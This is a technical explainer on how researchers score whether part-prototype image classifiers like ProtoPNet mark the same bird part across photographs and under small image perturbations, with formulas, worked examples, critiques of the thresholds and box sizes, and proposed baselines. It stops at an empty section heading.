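# Measuring the consistency and stability of prototype explanations in image classifiers

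## What a prototype explanation shows and what can vary in it

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores classes by how closely regions of an image match a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype is a vector in the network's feature space, where its layers represent images as numbers. Designers intend each prototype to stand for a single object part, such as the head of a particular woodpecker. The same comparisons serve as the explanation, which shows the user a heat map for each prototype, marking the closest match on the new image, next to a patch from a training image that illustrates the prototype.

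A prototype only works as an explanation if it matches the same part of the object in different images. If the heat map highlights a bird's head in one photograph and the feet in the next, explaining both with a picture of a head misleads the user about at least one of them. Researchers have proposed scores for how often this happens, mostly using photographs of birds.

### One woodpecker through ProtoPNet

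The first network of this type is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. A 2025 survey of the field, *This looks like what?*, still uses ProtoPNet to explain the whole family.

When ProtoPNet classifies a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it first passes the image through the convolutional layers of a standard network (such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34) pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection. These layers produce a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of $D$ numbers at each of its 49 positions. Chen and colleagues chose $D$ from 128, 256 and 512. Each position corresponds by location to a 32 × 32 pixel square of the photograph, but its vector can depend on pixels well outside that square.

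A prototype $\mathbf{p}$ is also a vector of $D$ numbers, so the network can compare it with the vector $\mathbf{z}$ at every position. The similarity is

$$s(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p})=\log\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. An exact match gives $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the highest possible value. At a squared distance of 1 the similarity has already dropped to about 0.7, and it tends to zero from there.

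The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map. The network keeps only the largest value from each map for classification. To explain the classification, it enlarges the whole map to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map, with a box around the most activated patch.

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each of 200 bird species. For each species, its last layer multiplies each prototype's maximum similarity by a weight and adds up the results. In the woodpecker example from Chen and colleagues, one red-bellied prototype has its highest similarity, 6.499, on the bird's head. Its weight is 1.180, so it adds 7.669 points to that species' total. A second prototype peaks on the wing and adds 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, a third adds 4.310, and the total for the species is 32.736. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a similar bird, gets 16.886, and the highest similarity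 the paper shows for it is 2.452. Softmax then converts the totals into probabilities, and the network correctly classifies the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker.

If $\epsilon$ is negligible, inverting the formula gives a squared distance of roughly 0.0015 for a similarity of 6.499 and roughly 0.09 for a similarity of 2.452. The points therefore rise steeply as matches become very close.

This arithmetic does not depend on where the maximum falls. A peak of 6.499 on the tail would add the same 7.669 points as one on the head. Training does not tie the prototype to a part either. Besides penalising wrong answers, it uses one loss term to pull at least one position in each training image towards some prototype of the right species, and another to push all positions away from the prototypes of other species. During this stage the weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5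 for those of other species. The only labels are species names. Chen and colleagues hoped that prototypes would settle on meaningful parts because parts distinguish species. This often seems to happen, but a prototype that alternates between two distinctive parts can lower the same loss terms.

### Projection and the source patch

Nobody can look at a vector of 128 numbers and see a beak. ProtoPNet gets its pictures from a training step called projection. For each prototype of species $k$, the procedure goes through every position of every training image of that species, finds the feature vector nearest to the prototype, and overwrites the prototype with it:

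$$\mathbf{p}\leftarrow\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{Z}_k}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_k$ is the set of all those feature vectors. With about 30 training images per species and 49 positions in each, it has roughly 1,500 members. After projection, the prototype is identical to the feature vector of one patch in one training image. A last training step readjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero.

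Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves the predicted class unchanged under certain conditions, including that no prototype moves far and that the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a lead of at least about 14 points. The theorem also assumes that the best-matching position in the image stays the same when the prototype moves, so it does not establish whether the heat map still highlights the same part after projection, which a user would want to know.

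ProtoPNet produces the picture by running the chosen training photograph through the fully trained network, enlarging the prototype's activation map, and cutting out the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above the map's 95th percentile. This rectangle is the source patch. Five per cent of the photograph is about 2,500 pixels, so one compact peak gives a patch about 50 pixels on a side, while two separate peaks give a larger patch that includes the area between them.

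The complete explanation therefore pairs a region of the test image with a patch of a training image. The two are matched because their feature vectors are close together, but the user sees neither vector and has to guess what the patches have in common. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) also lists the prototype's relevance as part of the explanation, meaning the points it contributed.

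People can misjudge what a prototype stands for even when the source patch and the matching region of the test image are both located correctly. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) give the example of a prototype from a white pelican that could stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. They changed one visual property of a photograph at a time and recorded how far the similarity fell. For a patch from a spotted catbird, texture, shape and contrast mattered and hue did not, although a person might pick out the green.

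### Three kinds of variation

After training, the source patch stays fixed, but the model produces a new heat map for each image. Three quite different comparisons between heat maps have overlapping names.

A prototype can activate on different body parts in different photographs of the same species. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) shows two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One activates on the head across photographs, while the other moves between the wing, belly and feet, even though the species, the network and the source patch stay the same. Huang and colleagues compute the share of test images in which a prototype's region includes the body part it covers most often. This share is 0.97 for the head prototype. For the other, the paper gives 0.33 in a caption and 0.13 in the text. One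 of these must be an error, but both are far below 0.97.

One can also compare a photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that ordinary JPEG compression can sharply reduce the similarity scores of patches that look much the same to a person before and after. This result concerns the height of a peak, while a heat map's stability depends on whether the peak moves. A change in height can move the peak, because the peak is the highest value among 49 positions. If compression lowers the value on the head but not on the wing, the peak can move to the wing. Huang and colleagues show a ProtoPNet prototype that moves to another part of the bird in this way after a slight perturbation.

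The remaining comparison reruns the explanation method on the same image. This matters for methods that rely on random sampling. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which can explain any classifier. It creates many randomly altered versions of the image, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple model that gives each region a weight. Different random versions lead to different weights. In an example from *GLIME* (2023), two runs with different random seeds and 16,384 samples produced explanations of one image with a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, found that regions change sign as well as rank between runs, so a region can count in favour of a class in one run and against it in the next.

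A trained ProtoPNet is free of this last problem. It computes an activation map in one pass without sampling anything, so the same image gives the same map. (Retraining with another seed would give other prototypes, but then the user has a different classifier to explain.)

Huang and colleagues, writing about part-prototype networks, use *inconsistency* for variation across different images and *instability* for variation under a small change to one image. This usage conflicts with much of the work on general attribution methods, which assign each input pixel or feature a share in an output. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines inconsistency as the average distance between explanations of one input under different random seeds, and instability as the average distance between the explanation of an input and the explanations of noisy copies. This instability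 is close to the prototype version, but it compares lists of importance values and does not refer to object parts. Bora and colleagues also use "inconsistency" for disagreement between runs, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures "consistency" as the average rank correlation between repeated LIME runs on the same page. On that definition, every method without randomness is perfectly consistent, including a ProtoPNet whose prototypes match different parts of the bird in different images.

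### CUB and its keypoints

Deciding whether two heat maps mark the same part requires an independent record of where the parts are. For birds, that record is CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species. Five workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk labelled each photograph, locating 15 parts, including the back, breast, eyes and legs, and recording whether each was visible. The median of the workers' clicks became the keypoint for each part.

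Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on this dataset without the keypoints, so the keypoints can be used as a check. They cropped the photographs with the bounding boxes that come with CUB, which gave the network some help in finding the bird but not its head. The standard split has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or about 29 test images per species.

The check has limits. A keypoint marks a single position, even for a part as large as a wing, so a heat map can lie on the wing and still miss its keypoint. Wah and colleagues caution that part locations have more annotation error and are more subjective than species labels. On the dataset's web page, they also warn that CUB's test images may overlap with ImageNet, on which ProtoPNet's convolutional layers were pretrained, so the network may have already seen some of the test birds.

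CUB is demanding because its birds appear in varied poses, including flying, swimming and perching half hidden behind branches. Matching the head across all these images is a harder test for a prototype than matching it across a few photographs of birds in profile.

### Why a few pictures are not enough

Chen and colleagues relied on pictures, rather than measurements, to show whether each prototype matches a single part. They argued that Broden, the labelled collection others had used for such measurements, did not suit a bird classifier because it might not contain the concepts that the network detects. For three prototypes, they displayed the most similar patches in the entire dataset, which were heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and feet of gulls. They wrote that it is "generally true" that the patches most similar to a prototype share one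 concept.

Three prototypes out of 2,000 is a small sample, but the way such pictures are selected is a bigger problem. They show the nearest patches in a dataset of nearly 12,000 photographs, which are by construction the prototype's closest matches. A user sees the prototype applied to a new photograph, where the best match may be mediocre. One of the 49 positions in the image always has the highest similarity score, so the software draws a box even when a branch hides the bird's head.

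An inconsistent prototype can also supply many pictures that make it look consistent. Suppose the cuckoo prototype that moves between body parts covers its most frequent part in 33% of test images. The species has 29 test images, so the prototype would cover that part in nine or ten of them, more than enough to fill a row in a figure. Even at 13%, there would be about four.

Picking the photographs at random prevents anyone from choosing favorable ones, but a sample of four can still mislead. A prototype that lands on the head 60% of the time will land on it in all four random photographs about 13% of the time. If all 2,000 prototypes were like that, about 260 of them would appear to land on the head every time.

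The alternative is to check every prototype on every test image of its species. Huang and colleagues did this with CUB's keypoints for ProtoPNets built on five convolutional networks. In each ProtoPNet, fewer than a third of the prototypes covered the same part in at least 80% of the images.

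## Test whether a prototype marks the same part across images

To produce that count, Huang and colleagues had to decide whether heat maps from two photographs mark the same part. Overlaying the maps does not work because the same part can appear in different places. Suppose a cuckoo faces left in one photograph, with its head in the upper left corner, and faces right in another, with its head in the upper right. If a prototype peaks on the head in both photographs, the two maps do not overlap. The maps would be nearly identical if the prototype instead peaked in the upper left corner of both, although that corner contains a head in one photograph and a tail in the other.

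Any measure that compares the maps pixel by pixel, such as rank correlation or intersection over union (IoU), would therefore score the wrong prototype higher. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Cropping each photograph to the bird and rescaling it removes much of the difference in position and size, but not in pose, so a preening bird would still have its beak against its back.

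Part labels solve this by recording where the same part is in each photograph. If the throat keypoint is 60 pixels from the left edge in one photograph and 170 pixels from it in another, those two positions correspond, whatever the bird's pose. It is enough to compare each map with the keypoints in its own photograph, rather than with the other maps, and check whether the same part name recurs.

### How to compute the consistency score

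Huang and colleagues score each prototype on all the test images of its species, including any that the network misclassifies. For a ProtoPNet with 224 × 224 pixel input, the steps are:

1. Run a test image through the network and enlarge the prototype's activation map to the size of the image.
2. Find the highest point of the enlarged map and centre a box of 72 × 72 pixels on it. This box is the prototype's corresponding region.
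3. For each of CUB's 15 parts, write 1 if the part's keypoint is inside the box and 0 if it is not.
4. Repeat this for every test image of the species and average the results, which gives one fraction per part.
5. Take the largest of the 15 fractions. If it is at least 0.8, the prototype is consistent.
6. Do the same for every prototype in the network and calculate the share that are consistent.

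Suppose the map peaks 80 pixels from the left edge and 48 from the top. The box then runs from 44 to 116 horizontally and from 12 to 84 vertically. A beak keypoint at (50, 60) and a throat keypoint at (70, 80) are inside the box, and a belly keypoint at (120, 130) is outside. The vector for this image therefore has a 1 for the beak and throat and a 0 for the belly.

In symbols, let $o_i^{j}(x)$ be the entry for part $i$ when prototype $j$ meets image $x$, and let $\mathcal{I}_j$ be the set of test images of that prototype's species. Then

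$$a_i^{j}=\frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{I}_j}o_i^{j}(x)}{|\mathcal{I}_j|},\qquad S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_i^{j}\ge\mu\}$$

where $M$ is the number of prototypes, $\mu$ is the threshold of 0.8, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Papers usually print $S_{\text{con}}$ as a percentage.

A prototype counts as consistent if at least one part reaches the threshold, no matter which part it is. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues show two prototypes from their own network on every image of one CUB class, Sayornis. Both count as consistent, although one covers the head, with a largest fraction of 1.00, and the other covers the feet, with 0.93.

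The procedure uses only the location of the activation map's peak, so a sharp peak on the throat gives the same vector as an almost flat map that happens to be highest there. It does not use the peak's height or the source patch. A prototype can therefore pass if its peak always falls on the feet, even if the source patch shown to the user is a picture of a head.

The box also differs from the rectangle that ProtoPNet draws for the user, because it always covers 5,184 pixels, about 10% of the image, while the rectangle varies in size. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes the 72-pixel box as centred on the midpoint of the localisation rectangle, whereas Huang and colleagues centre it on the maximum. This makes little difference when there is one compact peak, but with two separate peaks the midpoint can fall on a part that neither peak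 marks.

The consistency score depends on how the map is enlarged as well as on the network, and the method can change it a lot. Carmichael and colleagues scored the same trained networks with ordinary enlargement and with receptive fields. The receptive field of a position in the feature map is the set of pixels that can influence it. For a network built on VGG-13, the score rose from 43.7 with ordinary enlargement to 67.0 with receptive fields. For one built on ResNet-50, it fell from 53.5 to 47.9.

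### Parts that are not visible in every photograph

A bird in profile shows one eye, and a swimming bird hides its legs. With the average above, a prototype that covered the left eye every time it was visible would get only 0.5 if half the birds faced the other way. The main paper gives the formula in that form, but the supplement corrects it. Huang and colleagues divide each part's count by the number of images in which the part is visible:

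$$a_i^{j}=\frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{I}_j}o_i^{j}(x)}{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{I}_j}u_i(x)}$$

where $u_i(x)$ is 1 if CUB's annotators marked part $i$ as visible in image $x$ and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented example with 30 test images. A prototype's box covers the beak in 21 images and the throat in 21 images.

| Part | Images where it is visible | Images where the box covers it | Fraction of all 30 | Fraction of visible |
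|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 28 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Throat | 25 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

With the correction, the throat reaches 0.84 and the prototype passes, but without it both parts stay at 0.70 and the prototype fails. Two people who code different versions of the formula will therefore get different results for this prototype, even with identical boxes.

The correction can raise the consistency score but cannot lower it. A part that is not visible has no keypoint to fall inside the box, so the numerator stays the same, while the denominator stays the same or shrinks. If a part is not visible in any of the species' test images, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the code has to skip that part.

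The five images without a visible throat don't count toward the throat's fraction, so the prototype would still pass even if its box landed on a branch in all five. Excluding these images is reasonable in that no box can mark a hidden throat, but the user still sees a box on each of them.

Carmichael and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which divides by visibility for each image, inside the sum. Taken literally, it divides zero by zero whenever a part is out of sight, and it adds up hits without dividing by the number of images. In words, they describe a frequency across the applicable images, which matches the supplement's version, so that version is the one to implement.

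Carmichael and colleagues also merge each pair of left and right keypoints in CUB (eyes, legs and wings), which leaves 12 parts. They argue that a left eye and a right eye are semantically the same, that training flips images anyway, and that a prototype should not lose points for being insensitive to flips.

Merging left and right parts can raise or lower a prototype's score. If both legs are visible in every image and the box covers the left leg in half of them and the right leg in the other half, each leg gets 0.5, but the merged leg gets 1.0. Now suppose 15 birds show only their left eye and 15 show only their right, and the box covers every left eye and no right eye. This prototype passes with 1.0 when the eyes are separate parts, but gets 0.5 and fails when they are merged. Failing it seems better, since the prototype finds the eye only on birds that face one way.

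### Prototypes that several species share

Unlike ProtoPNet, some later networks share prototypes between species, so step 4 has no obvious set of test images for them. ProtoTree replaces ProtoPNet's last layer with a decision tree. ProtoPool gives each species a fixed number of slots and learns during training which prototype from a common pool should fill each one (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*).

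Huang and colleagues score a ProtoTree prototype on the 30 images that activate it most strongly, because a CUB species has around 30 images. They score a ProtoPool prototype on images of the species with the highest assignment score for it.

Neither rule is quite the same as the test applied to ProtoPNet. A ProtoTree prototype is tested on its 30 strongest matches, which are its best cases, much like the nearest patches that Chen and colleagues displayed. But those images may come from several species, and covering the same part in all of them could be harder. It is not clear which effect is larger. The ProtoPool rule looks easier to interpret but leaves out most of what a shared prototype does. A prototype shared by five species still counts as consistent if it covers the wing in the first and marks varying parts in the other four.

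The number of prototypes also matters, because the score is a share of them. Carmichael and colleagues list 202 prototypes for ProtoPool and 2,000 for ProtoPNet, so each prototype accounts for about half a percentage point of ProtoPool's score and a twentieth of a point of ProtoPNet's. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses three prototypes per class for its scores and reports that its advantage over earlier networks would grow with more.

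### Rare parts, crowded heads and the 0.8 threshold

Several weaknesses follow directly from the formula. The examples and probabilities here are deductions from it, not experimental results.

The visibility correction gives rarely visible parts too much influence. Suppose a grebe is swimming in 28 of its 30 test images, so its left leg is visible in only two. If the box covers the leg in both, the leg's fraction is 2/2 = 1.00 and the prototype passes, wherever the box falls in the other 28 images. Now take a prototype whose box covers a part 60% of the time. If the part is visible in two images, there is a 36% chance that the box covers it in both. If the part is visible in 28 images, the box must cover it in at least 23 for the prototype to pass, and the chance drops to about 1%. Since step 5 takes the largest of 15 fractions, a high fraction for one rarely visible part is enough for a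 prototype to pass. A simple remedy is to ignore any part that is visible in fewer than, say, ten of the species' test images, and to report that limit with the score.

The box is also large compared with a bird's head. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints are on the head and neck (beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes). The box extends 36 pixels from its centre in each direction, while neighbouring positions on a 7 × 7 map are 32 pixels apart. If the enlarged map peaks at the centre of a position's square, the boxes around four to nine of the 49 positions will contain any given keypoint away from the image's edges. A prototype could peak on the beak in ten images, on the crown in ten and on the throat in ten, and the box could still contain the visible eye in all 30.

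That prototype would count as consistent, which supports the claim that it marks the head but not that it marks the throat. A smaller box would separate the parts of the head better, but would more often miss the single keypoint of a wing or a belly. Huang and colleagues use 72 pixels for every network they test, a size that Carmichael and colleagues call arbitrary.

They say the same of the 0.8 threshold. If a part is visible in 28 images and a prototype covers it in 22, the prototype scores 0.79 and is treated as if it never covered the part. One more hit raises the score to 0.82, which is treated as perfect. Differences this small can easily be due to chance. If the photographs are independent draws, a prototype that covers a part 75% of the time in the long run will get at least 23 hits out of 28 about a quarter of the time. In the invented example, the prototype has 21 hits out of 25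 for the throat, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.94, so the data do not settle whether its long-run rate is above the threshold.

Carmichael and colleagues prefer a soft score, which averages the largest fractions of all prototypes without a threshold. Most of the soft scores they computed were between 0.6 and 0.8. In this range, networks with the same soft score can have very different consistency scores. If every prototype in a network has a largest fraction of 0.70, the soft score is 0.70 and the consistency score is 0. If half the prototypes have largest fractions of 0.60 and half have 0.80, the soft score is still 0.70, but the consistency score is 50.

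The soft score also loses information, since an average of 0.70 can come from uniformly mediocre prototypes or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. A histogram of the largest fractions would distinguish these cases, and readers could apply their own threshold to it.

A keypoint inside the box shows only that the peak is near a part. Carmichael and colleagues point out that prototypes also respond to oceans, tree branches and human hands. A prototype that responds to the branch under a bird's feet may have a leg keypoint inside its box in nearly every image, and would pass as a leg prototype. CUB has no label for water, so a prototype that consistently responds to open water still fails if its box contains no keypoint.

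There is some evidence that the background can greatly affect the consistency score. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) build prototypes by clustering the feature vectors of each species. Their supplement reports a consistency score of 29.67 when they clustered all the vectors, and 66.40 when they first used the best removal method to discard those that appeared to come from the background. Accuracy rose only from 88.42% to 90.82%.

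The consistency score also treats each prototype separately, so a network whose ten prototypes for each species were all copies of one good head prototype would score 100. Zhu and colleagues observe that several prototypes of a species often correspond to the same part. In one of their examples, the regions of three of the four most activated prototypes of a ProtoPNet overlap near the wing.

They propose a Distinctiveness Score to measure this. On each test image, they draw a fixed-size box for every prototype of the correct species, calculate the IoU of each pair of boxes, average over pairs and images, and subtract the result from 1. The score needs no part labels because it only compares boxes on the same image, where their pixels correspond.

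Unlike the formula, the pseudo-code in the supplement also pairs each box with itself. With five prototypes, these self-pairs alone would limit the score to 0.80. The published values are above 0.92, so their calculation must have excluded self-pairs, and implementations should follow the formula.

### Fixed and random boxes as baselines

Huang and colleagues crop the CUB photographs to the bird, as ProtoPNet does. This puts the bird's body near the middle of the image, so a box fixed there might cover a keypoint on the belly or wing in most photographs. A prototype that activates mostly near the middle could then get a high fraction without recognising any part. This problem should be smaller in the tests by Carmichael and colleagues, who leave the photographs uncropped to show that their network can locate the parts.

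Comparing each prototype with boxes that ignore the image's content would help to measure this effect. The simplest choice is a box at a random position. It covers a given keypoint away from the edges about 10% of the time, because it takes up about 10% of the image, and it has practically no chance of covering that keypoint in 23 out of 28 images. When a random box does pass, the part responsible will nearly always be one that is visible in only one or two images, so the random boxes' score is a useful estimate of how much rare parts inflate the result. It is a poor test of position, since almost any prototype will beat it.

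A constant box is a stronger baseline. For each species, one can try the box at all 49 positions on the training images, keep the position that most often covers the same part, and score that position on the test images. If the constant box passes for many species, we learn little from a prototype passing for the same species.

Another baseline comes from randomly exchanging the prototype's own boxes among the test images of the species and recomputing the largest fraction. The exchanged boxes keep the prototype's preferred positions but are no longer connected to the bird's pose. If the fraction in the earlier example fell from 0.84 to 0.60, most of the original value would come from throats being in similar places across photographs, and only the remaining 0.24 from the prototype following the throat when it moves. Averaging over many exchanges would make the estimate steadier.

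None of this requires running the network again, because the box positions and keypoints are already saved. Carmichael and colleagues include a random map as a baseline in a different test, where they restore an image's pixels a few at a time and measure how quickly a prototype's similarity recovers. The consistency score would benefit from the same kind of baseline.

### Part masks instead of keypoints

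A part mask records every pixel that belongs to a part, so it can replace both the keypoint and the fixed-size box. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, apply a threshold to the activation map to obtain a region $A$ and compare it with the mask $M$ of each part:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|M|}$$

A prototype is assigned to a part if the overlap exceeds a second threshold, $\tau$, which is 0.2 for CUB and 0.5 for FaceForensics++, a dataset of manipulated faces. A prototype can be assigned to several parts or to none.

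Dividing by the size of the part is meant to avoid putting small parts such as the beak at a disadvantage, but it can overcompensate. Suppose the activated region has 2,500 pixels and lies entirely within a wing of 8,000 pixels. The overlap is 0.31, which passes a threshold of 0.2 but not 0.5. If instead only 60 of the region's pixels fall on a beak of 200 pixels, the overlap is 0.30, almost the same, although nearly 98% of the region lies outside the beak. A region that covered the whole image would have an overlap of 1 with every part.

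Dividing by the size of the region instead gives 1.00 for the wing and 0.02 for the beak, which is closer to how a person would describe this map. This measure has the opposite bias, because a region of a few pixels scores 1.00 anywhere inside a part. Requiring a minimum value on both measures would rule out the worst cases but would add another threshold.

Lin and Wright use their assignments to calculate two scores, Coverage and Diversity. Coverage is the harmonic mean of the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part and the share of parts with at least one prototype. Diversity drops when prototypes for the same part activate on the same pixels or when a few parts have most of the prototypes. Lin and Wright warn that the redundancy term in Diversity may be sensitive to $\tau$. Neither score measures whether a prototype marks the same part from one photograph to the next. To measure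 that, one could replace step 3 of Huang and colleagues' procedure with the overlap test and keep the other steps.

CUB has no part masks, only keypoints and a mask of the whole bird. Lin and Wright do not describe how they obtained a separate mask for each part. Drawing a disc around each keypoint would require choosing a radius, which would be as arbitrary as the 72-pixel box.

The whole-bird mask is still useful for detecting prototypes that mark the background. Zhu and colleagues calculate a Comprehensiveness Score, the IoU between this mask and the combined activated regions of all prototypes of the correct species. The score is high only if the prototypes together cover most of the bird and little else. It does not identify parts, so it can only supplement the consistency score.

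Another network could supply the part masks, but its errors would then affect the measurement. If such masks are also used in training, the keypoints become a less independent check, because the network being tested has already received information about parts. *OPAL* (2026) compares several part-prototype networks and finds the highest consistency for LucidPPN. It suggests that this may be partly because LucidPPN trains with part masks generated by another network, PDiscoNet.

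Part labels of either kind are scarce outside CUB. Of the five benchmarks in *OPAL*, only CUB has them. Huang and colleagues also report consistency scores for PartImageNet, which has 24,095 images and 41 part categories. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the score to FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exact annotations for the beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. FunnyBirds has five parts instead of CUB's 15, so a prototype has fewer chances to reach the threshold. On the head, it labels only the beak and eye, while CUB has seven keypoints there. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same box and threshold.

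When images have no part labels, people have to judge whether a prototype is consistent. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) treated inconsistency in natural photographs as subjective and asked participants recruited online whether selected prototypes for birds, cars and pets were inconsistent. For the birds, it could also use CUB's keypoints to calculate purity, a related measure of how often a prototype's patches contain their most frequent part.

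## Test whether the explanation survives a small change to the image

A prototype can mark the head in every test photograph of its species but shift to the belly when some pixel values change slightly. The consistency score cannot detect this because it uses only the original photographs. Huang and colleagues took the problem from *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, in which Adrian Hoffmann and three colleagues made barely visible changes to CUB photographs and examined the effect on ProtoPNet's heat maps.

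### Two experiments from 2021

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that ProtoPNet's explanations only make sense to people if the network gives two patches a high similarity exactly when a person would find them similar. Their "Head on Stomach" experiment looks for patches that match for the network but not for a person. It starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that peaks in a sensible place, such as the head. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph $x$ that moves the peak somewhere else, by maximising

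$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}g_{ij}(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}g_{ij}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the activation map's value at position $(i,j)$, $S$ contains the positions of the original peak, and $T$ contains the positions where the peak should go. The constraint means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels.

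The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which at each step calculates the direction each pixel value must move to improve the objective, moves it 2 levels that way, and limits the total change to 8 levels. Hoffmann and colleagues ran 40 steps and altered only the patches involved. In one of their examples, the prototype of a bird's head became more similar to the stomach than it had originally been to the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

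They also measured how often the attack works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they attacked the five most activated prototypes and counted a success if at least one became more similar to the target patch than to its original patch. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

These rates are less extreme than they look. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would produce 93.0% per photograph. The target could also be any other patch, including a neighbouring one, so some successes may have left the prototype on the same part of the bird.

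Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, made the heat maps steadier, reducing the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed their photographs at 20% quality, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the most activated prototype, and fed in the uncompressed originals. In the examples they show, its similarity score fell sharply and the ranking of the prototypes changed when the compression was removed, although the two versions look much the same.

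The ResNet-34 network had learned to use compression artefacts as evidence of the species. It classified 82.14% of test photographs correctly when they had the same compression scheme as the training set, but only 46.12% of the originals. A user could not learn this from the heat map or the source patch. When the researchers instead compressed training images of all species at random, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 76.58% and 77.70%, and the similarities varied less.

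### How to compute the stability score

Hoffmann and colleagues' success rate does not use body parts. Huang and colleagues brought them in by reusing the boxes and keypoints from the consistency score:

1. Find the prototype's 72-pixel box on a test image and record its vector of 15 ones and zeros, as for the consistency score.
2. Add noise to the image, run it through the network again, and record the vector for the new box.
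3. Count the image as stable if the two vectors are identical in all 15 entries.
4. Calculate the share of stable images among all test images of the prototype's species.
5. Average these shares over all prototypes.

With the notation used for consistency, $\xi$ for the noise and $b_j$ for the share in step 4, this is

$$b_j=\frac{\big|\{x\in\mathcal{I}_j:\ o^{j}(x+\xi)=o^{j}(x)\}\big|}{|\mathcal{I}_j|},\qquad S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{b_1+b_2+\dots+b_M}{M}$$

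A prototype that is stable in 79% of images contributes 0.79 to the stability score, because this score has no threshold of 0.8. Hidden parts need no correction, because noise does not move the keypoints and a hidden part has a zero in both vectors.

In the earlier example, the box is centred on (80, 48) and contains a beak keypoint at (50, 60) and a throat keypoint at (70, 80). Suppose noise moves the peak by one position on the 7 × 7 map, or 32 pixels. If it moves left, to (48, 48), the new box still contains both keypoints and the image counts as stable. If it moves right, to (112, 48), the new box contains neither and the image counts as unstable. The peak moves the same distance in both cases, so the results differ only because of where the keypoints lay in the original box.

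Requiring all 15 entries to match is also stricter than the consistency score, which requires only one part. A prototype can be consistent but have low stability if its box always contains the visible eye but sometimes loses the throat. This should affect head prototypes most, because the head has seven keypoints close together and a small shift of the box can easily add or drop one. A prototype on the belly has fewer keypoints nearby, so its box can move further before any entry changes.

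The score is much more reliable for a whole network than for one prototype. With 2,000 prototypes and about 29 images for each, it averages nearly 58,000 comparisons. The score for a single prototype averages only 29, so if its true stability is 54%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Using several noisy copies of each image would therefore help identify the unstable prototypes.

### How strong the random noise is

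For their main results, Huang and colleagues use Gaussian noise, adding an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$ to every colour value. They do not state the pixel scale to which 0.2 refers, which makes a large difference to how strong the noise is.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 spans 51 of the 255 colour levels, enough to make a photograph obviously grainy. But networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive normalised values, which have been divided by roughly 0.225 for each colour channel. On that scale, 0.2 is only about 11 levels. The noise used by two people who both report "$\sigma=0.2$" could therefore differ in strength by a factor of more than four.

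Even 11 levels is more than the 8 that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed. Random noise does less damage per level because it isn't aimed at a particular change, so its effects on a feature vector partly cancel out. It is safest to report $\sigma$ in colour levels and plot the stability score for several values of $\sigma$. Weakening the noise can make a single score as high as one likes, since every deterministic network scores 100 at $\sigma=0$.

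### Noise aimed at the activation map

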